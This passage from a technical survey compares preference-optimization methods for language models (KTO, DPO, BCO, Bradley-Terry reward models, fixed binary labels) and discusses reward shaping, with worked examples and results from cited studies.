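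In the row above it, which replaces KTO's curve with log σ, KTO's scores fall close to DPO's on all three benchmarks. Both curves give little weight to accepted answers that the policy already favours, but log σ keeps nearly full weight on those that the policy has moved away from, while KTO's curve reduces it. Most of KTO's lead in this experiment therefore seems to come from giving less weight to examples that the policy fits badly.

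### Contradictory labels and hard examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain this with noise in the data. Different annotators contradict one another, and some labels are simply wrong. Their Theorem 4.3 considers a prompt with only two possible answers, a and b. A majority p of the comparisons favours a and the rest favour b. DPO's loss is lowest when

π(a) / π(b) = ( p / (1 - p) )^(1/β) · π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)

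Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the scattering answer to the sea answer. With β = 0.1, the first factor is (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. If the reference model is more than 58 times as likely to give the sea answer as the scattering answer, the optimal DPO policy is still more likely to give the sea answer. Ratios this large are common between whole answers, since an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its many tokens.

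Under KTO, the scattering answer appears as an accepted example in 60% of the comparisons and as a rejected one in 40%. If λ_D = λ_U, both labels have the same weight at any given z, so the net push is upward on the scattering answer and downward on the sea answer. Each update therefore raises the majority's answer relative to the other, whichever answer the reference model prefers.

The theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates. KTO's final policy has its own drawback in this two-answer case, because it doesn't reflect the size of the majority as DPO's does. KTO's net update always favours the majority's answer, so a 60% majority and a 95% majority both move the policy towards giving only that answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

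"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also concedes that KTO may ignore examples that are hard but correct. The policy and the reference model start out identical, so every answer begins with r = 0. An accepted answer reaches z = -40 mainly because updates from other examples have lowered z, perhaps because the answer resembles ones that annotators rejected. A bad answer accepted by mistake would end up there, but a correct solution written in an unusual way might too, and KTO reduces the weight of both.

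A lower β makes this less likely. With β = 0.01, an answer at z = -40 keeps 96% of the maximum weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower β and more passes over the data when KTO underfits. They expect DPO to do better than KTO on preference data with little noise and few contradictions.

### Unequal numbers of accepted and rejected answers

A collection of single labels rarely contains equal numbers of each kind. KTO corrects for this with its two weights. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of accepted and rejected answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping

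(λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U)

between 1 and 1.5. With one accepted answer for every ten rejected ones, λ_U stays at 1 and λ_D rises to between 10 and 15. They used 13.33 when they discarded 90% of the accepted answers.

The rule gives accepted answers 50% to 60% of the total weight, far more than the 10% to 20% that worked best for TOPR. TOPR's figure came from a different task, mathematics solutions that the model itself had written. Within the KTO experiments, the best ratio was 4 to 3 on the mixture of Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP but 1 to 1 on UltraFeedback, where halving λ_D cut the BIG-Bench Hard score to 30.5 and doubling it gave 45.3. The researchers suggest giving rejected answers the larger share of the weight for tasks where avoiding bad answers matters more than producing good ones, such as preventing toxic output.

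Accepted answers also seem harder to replace than rejected ones. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to language models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. In that setting, removing accepted answers lowered the win rate far more than removing rejected ones.

A dataset may contain only accepted or only rejected answers. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a widely used training library, recommends at least one example of each kind but notes that some users have succeeded with only one kind. It advises a cautious learning rate for training on rejected answers alone. Such data can make bad answers less likely but don't show what should replace them. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO, trained on accepted answers alone with a small β, gave about the same results as supervised fine-tuning.

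### BCO: the policy as a classifier

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, started from the standard classification problem of predicting whether an answer got a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Their classifier scores an answer with DPO's implied reward, s = β log(π / π_ref), so it needs no separate network, and σ(s) is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up. Training it with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, therefore changes the policy directly.

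For one accepted and one rejected answer, with scores s_w and s_l, the two losses are

DPO: -log σ(s_w - s_l) = log( 1 + e^(s_l - s_w) )

classifier: -log σ(s_w) - log σ(-s_l) = log( 1 + e^(s_l - s_w) + e^(-s_w) + e^(s_l) )

The classifier loss has two extra positive terms, so it is always larger than the DPO loss, and lowering it far enough must lower the DPO loss too. The classifier loss is also a sum of one term per answer, so the two answers don't need to appear together.

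The extra terms can be large. If the accepted answer scores 3 and the rejected one 1, the DPO loss is 0.13, because the accepted answer scores 2 points higher. The classifier loss is 1.36, nearly all of it because the rejected answer's score is positive. BCO reduces this mismatch by subtracting a shift δ from every score. For a single pair, the best δ is the midpoint, here 2, which lowers the classifier loss to 0.63. On unpaired data, BCO uses the midpoint between the average scores of accepted and rejected answers, and smooths it over time. This shift plays a role similar to KTO's z0, but it comes from the labelled answers and can be negative.

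Jung and colleagues tested the shift on paired data from Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback with two models, StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral 7B. Without the shift, the classifier loss did worse than DPO. With it, the loss did much better, and beat DPO for StableLM on Anthropic-HH and for Mistral on UltraFeedback. KTO improved only about half as much as DPO on Anthropic-HH. All methods used a learning rate of 1e-6, a fifth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, so the comparison probably understates KTO's performance.

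### Answers from different kinds of prompts

Even when a dataset has equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, the two groups can come from different kinds of prompts. If a model writes well but programs badly, most of its thumbs-up labels will come from writing requests and most of its thumbs-down labels from programming requests. Training could then make the model less likely to produce anything that looks like code, instead of teaching it to avoid bad code. KTO's λ weights can't fix this, because they give every rejected answer the same weight.

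BCO gives each rejected answer a weight that depends on its prompt:

weight = P(thumbs-up | prompt) / P(thumbs-down | prompt)

A small text-embedding model (137 million parameters) and a set of simple classifiers estimate these probabilities from the prompt alone. If a programming request has an estimated 20% chance of coming from the thumbs-up data, a rejected answer to it gets a weight of 0.25. A rejected answer to a writing request with an estimated 80% chance gets a weight of 4. This reweighting gives the rejected answers roughly the same mixture of prompts as the accepted ones. The drawback is that BCO learns least from rejections on the kinds of prompts where the model fails most often.

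To test the weighting, Jung and colleagues turned UltraFeedback's helpfulness scores into labels, with a thumbs-up for a score of 5 and a thumbs-down for anything lower. For answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo, conversational prompts had balanced labels, but factual and academic tasks had far fewer thumbs-up. They trained StableLM on these labels and compared its answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The plain classifier loss gave a win rate of 12.2%, the shift alone 13.8%, the prompt weighting alone 14.8% and both together 16.2%. Estimating the probabilities with one classifier instead of eight reduced the full method's win rate to 14.6%, so the gain depends on good estimates.

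A more controlled test took most accepted answers from one task and most rejected answers from another, and varied how many prompts had both. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both, KTO and BCO without the weighting made the model worse than before training at the task that supplied most of the rejected answers, while full BCO still improved it. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to four base models in the conference version of the paper and again found consistent gains.

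### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most of the results so far come from the researchers who designed the losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, tuned eight losses under a common procedure. Four were pairwise losses, like DPO, which depend only on the gap between two answers' scores. The other four were pointwise losses, which treat each answer separately. The pointwise losses didn't include KTO, but one of them, APO-Zero, is KTO's loss with z0 fixed at zero. Another, ASFT, is a classifier loss like BCO's but without the shift.

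On Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on the chat benchmark ArenaHard, and the pointwise losses scored between 13.5 and 17.3. The gap between DPO (19.0) and APO-Zero (17.3) is within the margin of error, but the separation between the groups is unlikely to be chance, because of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gave the largest difference. The same separation appeared on Mistral 7B, but the two groups were hard to tell apart on Llama 3.2 3B. On an easy summarisation task, APO-Zero had the highest win rate, 92.6%.

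Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to prompts whose answers all score high or all score low. In the earlier example with scores of 3 and 1, a pairwise loss is already small, but a pointwise loss keeps pushing the rejected answer's score down even though the order is right. They argue that this uses up model capacity that could have gone to harder examples. The gap does not show on easy tasks, where the model has capacity to spare, or on very hard ones, where it has too little. All their data were pairs, so the result favours DPO when pairs exist but does not apply to feedback that never came in pairs.

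KTO and DPO perform more similarly when the labels come from program tests. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained both on the same pool of candidate programs, accepting those that passed and rejecting those that failed. In one set of seven scores, KTO was ahead on five and DPO on two, and no gap exceeded 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Test labels are much less noisy than human preferences, so the noise explanation would predict an advantage for DPO, but the near tie gives that prediction little support.

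KTO's clearest advantage over DPO in independent tests is in safety training. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on preferences about cybercrime requests and tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. When OLMo-3-7B had no prior supervised fine-tuning, 76.5% of its answers passed a safety filter after KTO, compared with 58.1% after DPO. In a second experiment, a larger model supplied the preferred answers, and supervised fine-tuning on them raised the pass rate on the violence prompts to 95.6%. The rate fell to 63.1% when DPO was added but stayed above 95% with KTO.

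KTO did not transfer as well in summarisation. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. KTO's win rate was 38 points lower on the news articles. DPO's fell by about 32 points, but it had the benefit of supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries first.

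## What a reward model learns from comparisons, and what fixed labels lose

DPO, KTO and BCO don't use a separate reward model. Developers who do train one usually use the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, to fit it to comparisons between answers. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of players or teams from their match results. In reward modelling, the players are answers, and an annotator decides which answer wins each match.

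### The Bradley-Terry loss

Every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y). The probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) - r(x, b) )

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and four points 98%.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the assumptions about annotators behind this formula. Each answer has a true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution. Disagreement among annotators therefore sets the unit of the score. Two answers have the same score if annotators split evenly between them, and are many points apart if everyone prefers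 the same one.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For an accepted answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

-log σ(d), where d = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)

The derivative of -log σ(d) with respect to d is -(1 - σ(d)), so one training step gives

change in parameters ∝ (1 - σ(d)) · ( ∇r(x, y_w) - ∇r(x, y_l) )

The step raises the accepted answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score. Its size is the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator preferring the rejected answer. This is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the accepted answer leads by two points and 0.88 when it trails by two. The step shrinks as the accepted answer's lead, d, grows, but it never reaches zero, so no finite lead minimizes the loss for a single pair. The scores stay finite in practice because the same network must also fit other comparisons,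 some of them contradictory, and because training stops after a limited number of steps.

The model was designed for players who meet often. Sun and colleagues mention the public ranking Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 each. A typical preference dataset compares each answer only once, which is far too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for every answer. A reward model instead predicts the score from the text, so a comparison between two explanations of the sky's colour also changes the scores of similar explanations. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a network trained this way approaches the true scores as comparisons accumulate, except for an unknown constant.

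### A score without a zero

That constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that the loss contains only score differences between answers to the same prompt. So adding any number to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Scores of 3 and 1 for the two sky answers fit the data exactly as well as 103 and 101, or -5 and -7. If the scattering answer scores 3 and a pasta recipe scores 1, the scattering answer isn't necessarily a better response to its prompt than the recipe is to its own.

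The scores of real reward models can look odd for this reason. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (*HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2025) trained a reward model that topped the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. Its scores for the benchmark's answers ran from -33.5 to 2.65, so a developer who accepted every answer above zero would have rejected many good ones. They also trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Its scores typically stayed within that range, so a developer can use a fixed cut-off.

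The lack of a fixed zero in a reward model's scores does not change the best policy under a KL penalty, because the normalizer Z(x) cancels any constant added to all the scores for a prompt. Subtracting the group mean in GRPO also cancels it.

Labels of +1 and -1 fix both a zero and a scale. Every accepted answer scores one point above neutral and every rejected answer one point below, so the two answers in a pair are always two points apart. In offline training without a baseline, an answer's position relative to zero determines whether the model learns to imitate or suppress it, but an annotator who only compared two answers never specified where zero lies.

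Comparing answers to different prompts would put all the scores on one scale, leaving one unknown constant for the whole dataset instead of one per prompt. Sun and colleagues found that this improved their reward models, most of all when the two answers to a single prompt were of similar quality. However, they simulated the annotators, and a person may find it much harder to compare an explanation of the sky with a recipe than to compare two answers to the same prompt.

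### A classifier trained on single labels

Sun and colleagues also questioned whether a reward model needs to be trained on pairs, since picking the best of several answers only requires ranking them correctly. They split each comparison into two examples, one answer that won and one that lost, and trained an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. The classifier's logit serves as the reward. It estimates the log-odds that an answer would beat a randomly chosen alternative, whereas the Bradley-Terry score also accounts for which answer it was compared with.

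A reward model is trained on the same data that fixed labels use, a plus or a minus on each answer. But a network learns from these labels first, so the label on one answer affects the scores of similar answers, and the network can also score new answers.

The researchers compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in over 12,000 runs, using six base models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. A strong existing reward model simulated the annotator, making more labeling errors when two answers were close in quality. Each trained model then selected the best of 500 answers to every test prompt, and the strong model scored the selected answer. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. With more errors, up to 38% in the noisiest setting, the classifier's performance fell less and it did better than Bradley-Terry. In a separate test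 with a fixed level of annotator skill, the classifier did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

Real preference data are probably often noisier than that 10% threshold. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models as reward models on the Anthropic data. None reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1). Oprea and Bâra attribute these scores to pairs whose answers differ only subtly and to annotators who value different things. But wrong or ambiguous labels can't fully explain the scores, because adding features such as length and toxicity raised the best one to 0.84.

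The 12,000 runs show that single labels can train a useful reward model. They are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because choosing the best of 500 answers depends only on the order of the scores, while training a policy under a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between them. The reward models were also small networks or decision trees using fixed numerical summaries of the text, so the 10% threshold might be different for a full-sized reward model.

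### What labelling does to a comparison

An annotator compares two good explanations of why the sky is blue and prefers the one that also explains red sunsets. Fixed labelling gives the other explanation -1, the same label as the answer about the sea, and training directly on that label makes the model less likely to give a correct answer. A reward model that has learned from other comparisons what good explanations look like can score these two 5.5 and 5, both well above the answer about the sea.

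The loss of information is easier to see when answers appear in more than one comparison. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to D. The last column gives the scores between -1 and +1 that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Answer | Labels | Average label | Best Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | -1, +1 | 0 | +0.33 |
| C | -1, +1 | 0 | -0.33 |
| D | -1 | -1 | -1 |

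B and C each won once and lost once, so they have the same average label even though an annotator preferred B to C. The labels do not record which response each was compared with. A Bradley-Terry model gives them different scores because B lost only to A, while C lost to B.

In a large dataset, an answer's label therefore depends partly on which answer it happens to be paired with. An excellent answer gets -1 if it is paired with a slightly better one, and a poor answer gets +1 if it is paired with nonsense. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss can correct for this when a chain of comparisons connects the answers, or when the network detects that their text resembles answers from other comparisons. Without either connection, the reward model has no more information about the answers' relative quality than the fixed labels provide.

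### Win rates and log-odds

Now suppose many annotators compare the same two answers, and the first wins a share w of the time. It gets +1 in a share w of the comparisons and -1 in the rest, so its average label is

w - (1 - w) = 2w - 1

Its opponent's average is the negative of this. For the same judgements, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

-w · log σ(d) - (1 - w) · log σ(-d)

The derivative is zero when σ(d) = w, so the best score difference is the log-odds of winning:

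d = log( w / (1 - w) )

| Win rate | Winner's average label | Gap between the two average labels | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 4.6 |

When two answers win about equally often, the gap between their average labels nearly equals the Bradley-Terry gap, because it is the linear approximation to the log-odds around a win rate of one half. The two gaps differ much more when one answer nearly always wins. Raising the win rate from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the losses to a tenth and more than doubles the Bradley-Terry gap, from 2.2 to 4.6, but raises the winner's average label only from 0.8 to 0.98.

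The difference also appears in the trained policy. With β = 1, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the winner's probability relative to the loser's by the exponential of the gap between their rewards. For win rates of 0.9 and 0.99, average labels give factors of about 5 and 7, while Bradley-Terry scores give 9 and 99. Unlike both, KTO moves towards the majority's choice when labels contradict each other, whatever the size of the majority.

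The larger range of the log-odds makes them informative but also sensitive to annotator errors. If an answer wins nine comparisons out of ten, its estimated log-odds are 2.2, but if it wins all ten, they are infinite. A single annotator's mistake can make that difference, while the average label only moves between 0.8 and 1. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

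Most datasets contain no graded win rates for fixed labels to lose. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, point out that a pair usually appears only once, so its observed win rate is 0 or 1. They calculated that estimating a true win rate between 0.3 and 0.7 to within 10 percentage points would take 28 to 97 judgements per pair, depending on the win rate and the confidence required. A reward model can learn degrees of preference from single judgements only by pooling many similar pairs.

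Lin and colleagues recommend pairs with a large and consistent gap in quality rather than close comparisons. They had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from the Anthropic data 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest gap in reward-model score, all 12 verdicts agreed for more than half the pairs, and GPT-4 matched the original label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gap, the verdicts were unanimous for fewer than 40% of pairs. Lopsided pairs show little about how much better one answer is, which is a reason to use close ones, but a single judgement on a close pair is a poor guide to which answer is better. Lin and colleagues' advice is therefore more practical when each pair is judged only once. It matters at least as much for fixed labels, because a label on a close pair has the same full weight as any other.

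### How often is not how much

Even a perfectly known win rate may not measure what a developer cares about. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting a spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so both corrections get nearly the same log-odds. In the paper's example, one model fixes a medical error worth 100 units, and another improves the style of two other answers by 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although it is much less useful.

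They prove that no algorithm using only such comparisons can always find the most preferred model among those it could produce. The result applies to both reward models and fixed labels, since both start from the same choices. It concerns trade-offs between prompts, and comparisons are still enough to find the best answer to a single prompt.

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected judgements on more than 25,000 pairs, and the question added roughly 6% to 10% to the annotation time. A version of DPO trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO. That comparison favours the new method, because ordinary DPO is not trained on amounts of money and its scores need not match that scale. They also report better results on ArenaHard, which are more relevant to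 a developer.

### Slightly better and much better

A cheaper way to record strength is to let annotators choose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better". A dataset of +1 and -1 labels discards these grades, and so does the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Developers have added the grades to that loss in several ways. Llama 2 required a larger score gap for stronger preferences, with margins such as 3, 2, 1 and 0. HelpSteer2-Preference multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, so that a strong preference counted as several weak ones. Others replaced the certain label with a probability such as 0.95 or 0.75.

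In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that someone has to pick all these numbers by hand. Their reward model instead learns thresholds on the score difference. If the thresholds are 0.5, 2.5 and 5, a score difference of 3.5 gives "better" a probability of 55%, "slightly better" 22% and "much better" 18%. The remaining 5% covers a tie or a preference for the other answer. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the recorded grades more probable. It also needs a penalty on large thresholds, because without one it could keep lowering the loss by making all the scores and thresholds larger.

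The strongest version of the method made 282 ranking errors on RewardBench, 35% fewer than the 433 made by plain Bradley-Terry. The average score gap in the wrong direction also fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50, but this figure is harder to interpret. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed range, and the penalty on thresholds probably shrinks all the new model's scores, so the gap would fall even if the errors were just as large relative to the model's other scores.

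The gains are less consistent against the hand-set alternatives. Afsharrad and colleagues tested three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks, and their best version had the highest overall score in seven of the twelve combinations. For Zephyr trained on HelpSteer2, it scored 0.768 on RewardBench, while the method that turns grades into probabilities scored 0.807. Recording preference strength seems to help more reliably than any particular way of using it.

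The HelpSteer2 experiments of Wang and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison, because annotators both rated and compared the same answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of such pairs, so ratings miss distinctions that comparisons capture. On RewardBench, the reward model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5, the one trained with that loss multiplied by preference strength scored 92.7, and the one trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. Training on the ratings first and then on the weighted comparisons gave 93.7. The same weighting made almost no difference to DPO, which scored 52.8 on ArenaHard without it and 52.9 with it.

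Annotators can also supply the zero point that comparisons leave undefined. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that assigns a probability to each grade on a fixed scale. Labels of good, normal and bad tie regions of the scale to absolute quality, so two good answers can both fall in the upper region, with the preferred one higher. Across three benchmarks, the extra labels raised average ranking accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. Their main benefit is a meaningful cut-off between answers to accept and answers to reject, which ranking tests can't measure.

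### The best labels for a dataset without repeats

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Binary Reward Labeling* that fixed labels are in one sense the best possible summary of the comparisons, although they look crude. If no item appears twice in a preference dataset, the numbers between -1 and +1 that best account for the recorded choices are +1 for every accepted item and -1 for every rejected one.

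If each item appears in only one comparison, raising the accepted item's number or lowering the rejected item's number always lowers the loss, so both numbers go to the limits. This holds for any loss that falls as the gap between the two numbers widens, including the Bradley-Terry loss. The argument fails when items repeat, as in the chain from A to D, where the best scores for B and C were +0.33 and -0.33. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the average labels are no longer optimal in that case.

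The lemma concerns only how well the labels fit the choices in the file. Two sky answers might have true rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. Under Bradley-Terry, an annotator would prefer the first only 52.5% of the time. If a single annotator judges the pair and prefers the first, the true rewards have a loss of 0.64 on that choice. The labels +1 and -1 have a loss of only 0.13, because they overfit this one chance result, predicting it with 88% confidence. If many more annotators judged the same pair, the average loss would be 0.69 for the true rewards and 1.08 for the labels.

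The lemma also does not cover answers outside the dataset. Xu and colleagues similarly describe reward modelling as inferring rewards for new cases and reward labelling as interpreting the cases at hand. A reward model fits the recorded choices less closely because one network has to account for all of them, but this restriction also allows it to generalise.

The researchers tested the labels on control tasks, in which a program learns to move a simulated body. They used nine datasets of recorded movements for the bodies HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They cut the recordings into 20-step clips and used the true rewards to generate a preference for each pair of clips. One method gave every step in a clip +1 if the clip was preferred and -1 if it wasn't. Another trained a reward model on the same comparisons and used its scores as the rewards. A standard offline algorithm then learned from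 each set of rewards.

| Source of the rewards | Total score over nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 587 |
| Reward model | 506 |
| True rewards | 765 |

The labels did better than the reward model on seven of the nine datasets. Some of the differences, such as 28.5 against 24.4 on one Hopper dataset, are small compared with the variation between runs. The labels also did at least as well in further tests with repeated clips, although the lemma doesn't apply there.

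These results provide little evidence about language models. The experiments covered only control tasks, which Xu and colleagues name as a limitation. The reward model also scored only movements already in the dataset, so its ability to score new ones could not affect the results. In addition, the offline algorithms typically learn a counterpart of PPO's value model that takes the body's position and movement as input. This network averages the labels of similar steps, which restores some of the gradation that each label lacks. Training a language model directly on labels has no such intermediate step unless the developer adds one, such as the value head in offline PPO.

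Xu and colleagues attribute the labels' advantage to the information they retain. In the tests with repeated clips, accepted and rejected clips were 1.6 to 1.9 points apart under the labels but only 0.3 to 0.4 points apart under the reward model. But a wider gap isn't necessarily more informative, since multiplying every score by five would widen the gap without adding information. The reward model's rewards may just have been too small for the algorithms' settings.

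### Three answers under the KL penalty

For example, a language model might have three possible answers to a prompt: one excellent, one acceptable and one bad. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and β is 1. The fixed labels are +1 for the first two and -1 for the third, while a reward model scores the three answers 2, 0 and -2.

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r) and rescales the products to sum to 1. With labels, the products are 0.1 · e = 0.27, 0.4 · e = 1.09 and 0.5 / e = 0.18, which sum to 1.54. With scores, they are 0.74, 0.40 and 0.07, which sum to 1.21.

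| | Excellent | Acceptable | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Best policy with labels +1, +1, -1 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Best policy with scores 2, 0, -2 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Both policies give far fewer bad answers than the reference model. Training with labels leaves the acceptable answer four times as common as the excellent one, as it was before training, but training with scores makes the excellent answer almost twice as common as the acceptable one.

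Larger labels would not help, because the ratio between the accepted answers would stay at 1 to 4. Labels of +2, +2 and -2 give probabilities of 0.20, 0.79 and 0.02. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, as β falls towards zero, the best policy for any two-valued reward approaches the reference model with all rejected answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Here, the accepted answers would approach 0.20 and 0.80. With graded scores, the probability of the excellent answer would instead approach 1.

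Labels can express some gradation if annotators compare all three answers. The excellent answer then wins twice, the acceptable one wins once and loses once, and the bad one loses twice, so their average labels are +1, 0 and -1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.32, 0.47 and 0.21. Compared with the plain accept-or-reject labels, this makes the excellent answer more likely relative to the acceptable one, but it also makes the bad answer more likely because the acceptable answer's label has dropped to 0.

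Keeping the ratio between accepted answers can also be an advantage. If the first two answers were equally good and the reward model scored one higher only because it was longer, training on its scores would push the policy towards longer answers, while training on fixed labels would not.

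## Reward shaping: from raw scores to two values

Reward shaping means changing a reward's values or timing. Developers often shape a reward model's scores before training on them. They may subtract a baseline, divide by the spread, cap the highest values, or bend the scale so that it flattens at the top. If they bend it sharply enough, only two values remain, and each score becomes +1 or -1. Some kinds of shaping only help the policy learn faster, but others change which policy is best.

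### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

A score that arrives at the end of an answer gives no hint about which tokens earned it, so a developer may want to add smaller rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out when this is safe in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method gives every state a number Φ, called its potential. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. A step from state s to state s' then earns the extra reward

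γ · Φ(s') - Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor, usually at or near 1 for language models. With γ = 1, the extra rewards along an answer add up to Φ(end) - Φ(start), because each potential in between occurs once with a plus and once with a minus. If every finished answer has a potential of 0, the total is -Φ(start), which is the same for all answers to a prompt. The best policy therefore stays the same, with or without a KL penalty.

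Suppose the potential rises from 0 to 0.6 when an answer about the sky first mentions scattering. The policy earns 0.6 at that token and loses 0.6 when the answer ends, so it gets an earlier signal but no answer gains an advantage. By contrast, with a plain bonus of 0.6 for each mention, a wrong answer that repeated the word five times would earn -1 + 3 = 2, while a correct answer that used it once would earn only 1 + 0.6 = 1.6.

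Ng and colleagues mention a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. They also proved that potential-based rewards are the only extra rewards that are safe in every environment. PPO's advantage contains the same expression, with the value model's estimate in place of Φ.

Rounding can break this guarantee. *Active Object Localization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) trained a program to move a box over an object in an image. It measured success by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the box and the correct box divided by the total area they cover. The change in IoU at each step is a potential-based reward, with IoU as the potential. But the program received only the sign of the change, +1 for an improvement and -1 otherwise, because the researchers thought two values would show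 more clearly which moves were good. Suppose three steps each raise IoU by 0.1 and a fourth lowers it by 0.3, returning the box to its starting IoU. The changes add up to zero, but their signs add up to +2, so a program could in principle earn reward by repeating such a cycle.

### Moving and stretching the score

In most RLHF, the reward model scores only the finished answer, and shaping means replacing its score r with some function of r. These are the common linear choices:

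- centring: r - r_ref, where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt
- scaling: c · r
- standardising: (r - μ) / s, with the running mean μ and standard deviation s of recent scores
- min-max scaling: (r - r_min) / (r_max - r_min), with the lowest and highest scores so far

Centring the scores leaves the best policy under a KL penalty unchanged, but scaling them has the same effect as changing the penalty's coefficient, β. Doubling every score with β = 0.1, for example, gives the same best policy as keeping the scores and setting β to 0.05. Standardising divides the scores by their spread, so the penalty's relative strength changes if the spread changes during training. If the spread grows from 1 to 2, the penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the scores.

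Applying a curved function to the scores changes some gaps between them more than others. If the function always rises, the top-scoring answer to a prompt stays on top. But under a KL penalty, the gaps determine how much more likely one answer becomes than another, so the curve changes the best policy. Clipping, which replaces every score beyond a limit with the limit, also creates ties between answers that the reward model had scored differently.

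### A log-sigmoid for diminishing returns

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a curve from a yes-or-no idea of quality. They counted an answer as good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The policy they wanted gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by P(good)^(1/β). The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the same probability by exp(reward/β), so the two match if the reward is log P(good). Under the Bradley-Terry model, P(good) is σ(r - r_ref), which gives

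reward = log σ(r - r_ref)

The log-sigmoid is almost a straight line far below the reference score and soon flattens above it. Suppose one answer would beat the reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so with β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10. Training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A reward model can hardly tell such answers apart reliably, so the smaller factor seems more sensible.

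Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so shaping them requires a reference answer. A classifier trained on single accept-or-reject labels doesn't need one. Its score r already gives the probability of acceptance as σ(r), so the matching reward is log σ(r).

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpfulness, they set the reference score at the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's answers. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with a prompted PaLM 2 model. On both evaluations, the transformed reward did better than the raw one at every distance from the starting model. It also led to fewer of the habits that raw scores encouraged, such as formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult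 a professional.

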